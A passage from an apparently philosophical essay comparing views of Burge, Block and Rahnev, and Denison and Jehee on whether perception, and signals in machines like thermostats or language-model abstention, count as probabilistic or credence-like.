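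In the rats, the neurons' activity predicted both waiting times and later changes of strategy, which is evidence that the signal has several uses. The evidence for its invariance covers only smells and sounds. The small networks combined cues almost optimally, but researchers could not show that the layer they examined did more than preserve its inputs. Networks that predict symbols from a hidden process would need to be treated separately. In language models, confidence and the threshold given in the instructions together affected whether the model abstained, but the two were usually not on the same scale.

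Adding up each system's "shown" answers would be misleading. The thermostat and language-model abstention each have one, but for different properties. If someone raised the penalty for mistakes, the language model would probably abstain more often, while the thermostat would behave the same. The pea root also has one "shown", but its other five cells are untested, so a few successful experiments could raise its total to six even though the pea itself had not changed. We also have no rule for how many extra uses would make up for a failure to combine evidence.

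Which answers matter depends on how someone wants to use the signal. An engineer who plans to change the penalties needs to know whether the effect depends on the stakes. Source invariance matters more to an engineer who will keep the penalties fixed but send the machine to a hotter country.

A state's label, like a total score, is a poor guide to whether the state works as a probability. Lippl and colleagues discuss the variational auto-encoder, a type of network designed around a probability distribution over hidden variables. In practice, the distribution may only help to keep the network from fitting its training data too closely, and other methods can do this about as well. Lippl and colleagues therefore consider the representation arguably non-probabilistic.

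### Burge's boundary at perception

Some philosophers and scientists think a real boundary exists. Tyler Burge places it between perceiving something and merely registering information about it. For him, the mark of perception is *perceptual constancy*, the ability to perceive a feature as the same while its effects on the senses change. For example, a plate still looks round when it is tilted and its image on the eye becomes an ellipse.

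Burge argues in *Perception* (2014) that perception is the most primitive kind of representation in a distinctively psychological sense. Earlier stages of sensory processing don't qualify. In *Reply to Block* (2014), he says that the states in these earlier stages correlate with features of the environment, and have the function of doing so, but it is not part of their nature to be accurate or inaccurate. In the abstract of his talk *Some Remarks on Perceptual Constancies* (2017), he adds that even plants register information in this way, and that science explains this registration differently from perception.

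This difference in explanation is the best argument for the boundary. Once we know that a state in a leaf correlates with sunlight and that this helped the plant's ancestors survive, calling the state accurate explains nothing more. But to explain how vision identifies the same round plate from many different images, we have to say what it gets right and when it goes wrong. So Burge could accept that eyes evolved in tiny steps and still hold that perception is distinct in kind.

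One response is that constancies vary in how well they work and in how many conditions they cover. Another comes from a review of Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The reviewer objects that the border between human perception and conceptual thought is fluid, which is hard to reconcile with Burge's neatly modular account.

Even if Burge is right, this boundary doesn't separate switches from credences. An animal might recognise a predator at any distance and in any light, and always respond by freezing. It would have a perceptual constancy but use it like a switch. B has no perceptual constancies, yet it uses r as a probability in several decisions. Source invariance resembles constancy because both require the same internal response to different inputs, but constancy concerns the feature itself, while source invariance concerns uncertainty about the feature.

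### Block and Rahnev's demand for real probabilities

Ned Block and the psychologist Dobromir Rahnev would draw the line much higher. They wrote the sceptical half of the joint paper *Is perception probabilistic?*, and Rachel Denison and Janneke Jehee wrote the other half. Block and Rahnev call perception *strongly probabilistic* only if the brain itself assigns probabilities, these obey the axioms of probability, and they cover everything the person can perceive. Under these axioms, probabilities are never negative, they add up to 1 over all the possibilities, and the probability that one of several mutually exclusive possibilities is true is the sum of their individual probabilities.

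*Weakly probabilistic* perception requires only that an experimenter can define a distribution for some particular feature, and that behaviour depends on more than one summary of it, such as both its mean and its variance. (Kalburge and Lengyel's strong and weak representations are different, since they concern what a layer keeps and discards.)

Block and Rahnev imagine a single-celled organism to show how little the weak version requires. One of its two sensors detects a molecule that a food gives off, and the other detects a molecule whose level happens to rise with the first sensor's precision. The organism approaches whenever the sum of the two readings exceeds a threshold. An observer could say that it approaches only when it is sure that food is there, so it has weakly probabilistic perception, even though nothing in it assigns probabilities. Block and Rahnev think that all the existing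 evidence, including the brain recordings, supports only the weak version.

They also doubt that the strong version could be true. People can learn to recognise endless new kinds of objects, and a brain can hardly have assigned a probability to "mobile phone" before encountering one. If it assigns probabilities only to familiar kinds, it is unclear how it would determine when to add a new kind.

They themselves propose that perception provides a best guess together with a measure of uncertainty. Suppose an object looks green, with 60% confidence. The remaining 40% might be mostly for blue or mostly for yellow, and someone with only a best guess and its uncertainty would have no basis for choosing which of the two to bet on. For a yes-or-no question such as whether a part is faulty, the two views are equivalent, because 30% for "faulty" leaves 70% for "sound". Experimental results are mixed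 on whether people have more than one interpretation available. Block and Rahnev also caution that having several interpretations would not show that the brain assigns probabilities to them.

Block and Rahnev mention that someone could combine parts of the strong and weak definitions, but they set such intermediate versions aside because they know of nobody who defends them. B would be an intermediate case. It uses its own value of r, and r and 1 − r obey the probability axioms, but they cover only a single fault.

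### Denison and Jehee's reply

Denison and Jehee defend probabilistic perception with a less demanding definition, under which a neural response represents a probability distribution if the distribution can be written as a function of the response and the information is available to later processes. The brain's generative model can be incomplete or wrong, so their view is compatible with errors and biases.

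They give two main reasons to think that brains pass on more than a single best guess. First, in recordings from visual cortex, the width of the decoded distribution predicted adjustments in behaviour. The best estimate did not change with uncertainty, so it could not have guided these adjustments. Second, people allow for uncertainty that comes from their own inattention rather than from the stimulus. A simple stand-in such as contrast would miss some changes in uncertainty. For instance, looking at a pattern for longer makes its tilt clearer but leaves its contrast the same.

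They do not discuss the two-sensor organism, but their second condition could exclude it. The organism responds only to the sum of its readings, so it behaves the same way when the food sensor reads 6 and the precision sensor reads 0 as when both read 3. Yet a strong reading from a sensor with almost no precision is poor evidence of food. The two readings together may carry enough information for a distribution, but adding them discards that information before it can affect behaviour.

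Denison and Jehee argue that brains use more than a mean and a variance, citing evidence that people rely on priors that are not bell curves when they judge tilt or speed. But they concede that existing data do not rule out a compromise, in which the visual system calculates with full distributions but passes on only a few summaries, such as a mean and a variance. They find it more plausible that computations are similar throughout the cortex, though they expect some information to be lost along the way. The compromise would not meet their definition, under which later processes can also use other features of the distribution, such as whether it is lopsided. They therefore draw the line between passing on a few summaries and passing on the distribution itself, though its finer details may be passed on less accurately.

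### Rahnev's doubt about the word "probabilistic"

By the time of the Vision Sciences Society symposium, Rahnev had concluded that nobody could define "probabilistic perception". The collaborators had hoped to agree quickly on a definition and then design experiments, but two years later they were still debating it. Rahnev argued that probability distributions are mathematical objects that do not easily apply to brains. In practice, researchers seemed to call perception probabilistic if it contained anything beyond a single estimate. That is almost trivially true of perception, so their use of the term mainly reflected how they felt about Bayesian theories.

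Rahnev suggested asking how complex perceptual representations are, and argued that those available for decisions are simple and impoverished. This replaces the boundary with a scale, but a representation's complexity doesn't determine how widely a system uses it. A controller could have a full record of the machine's vibrations, which is far more complex than r, and use it only to trip a relay. B's r is a single number, yet B uses it in every decision about the part.

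Rahnev's doubt is a good reason not to rely much on the word "probabilistic", or on "credence-like" as a label for a whole system. It is a weaker objection to the six questions in the table, because an experimenter can test whether a signal's effect changes with the stakes, or whether two causes of equal uncertainty produce the same signal, without first deciding what it means for a brain to contain a probability distribution.
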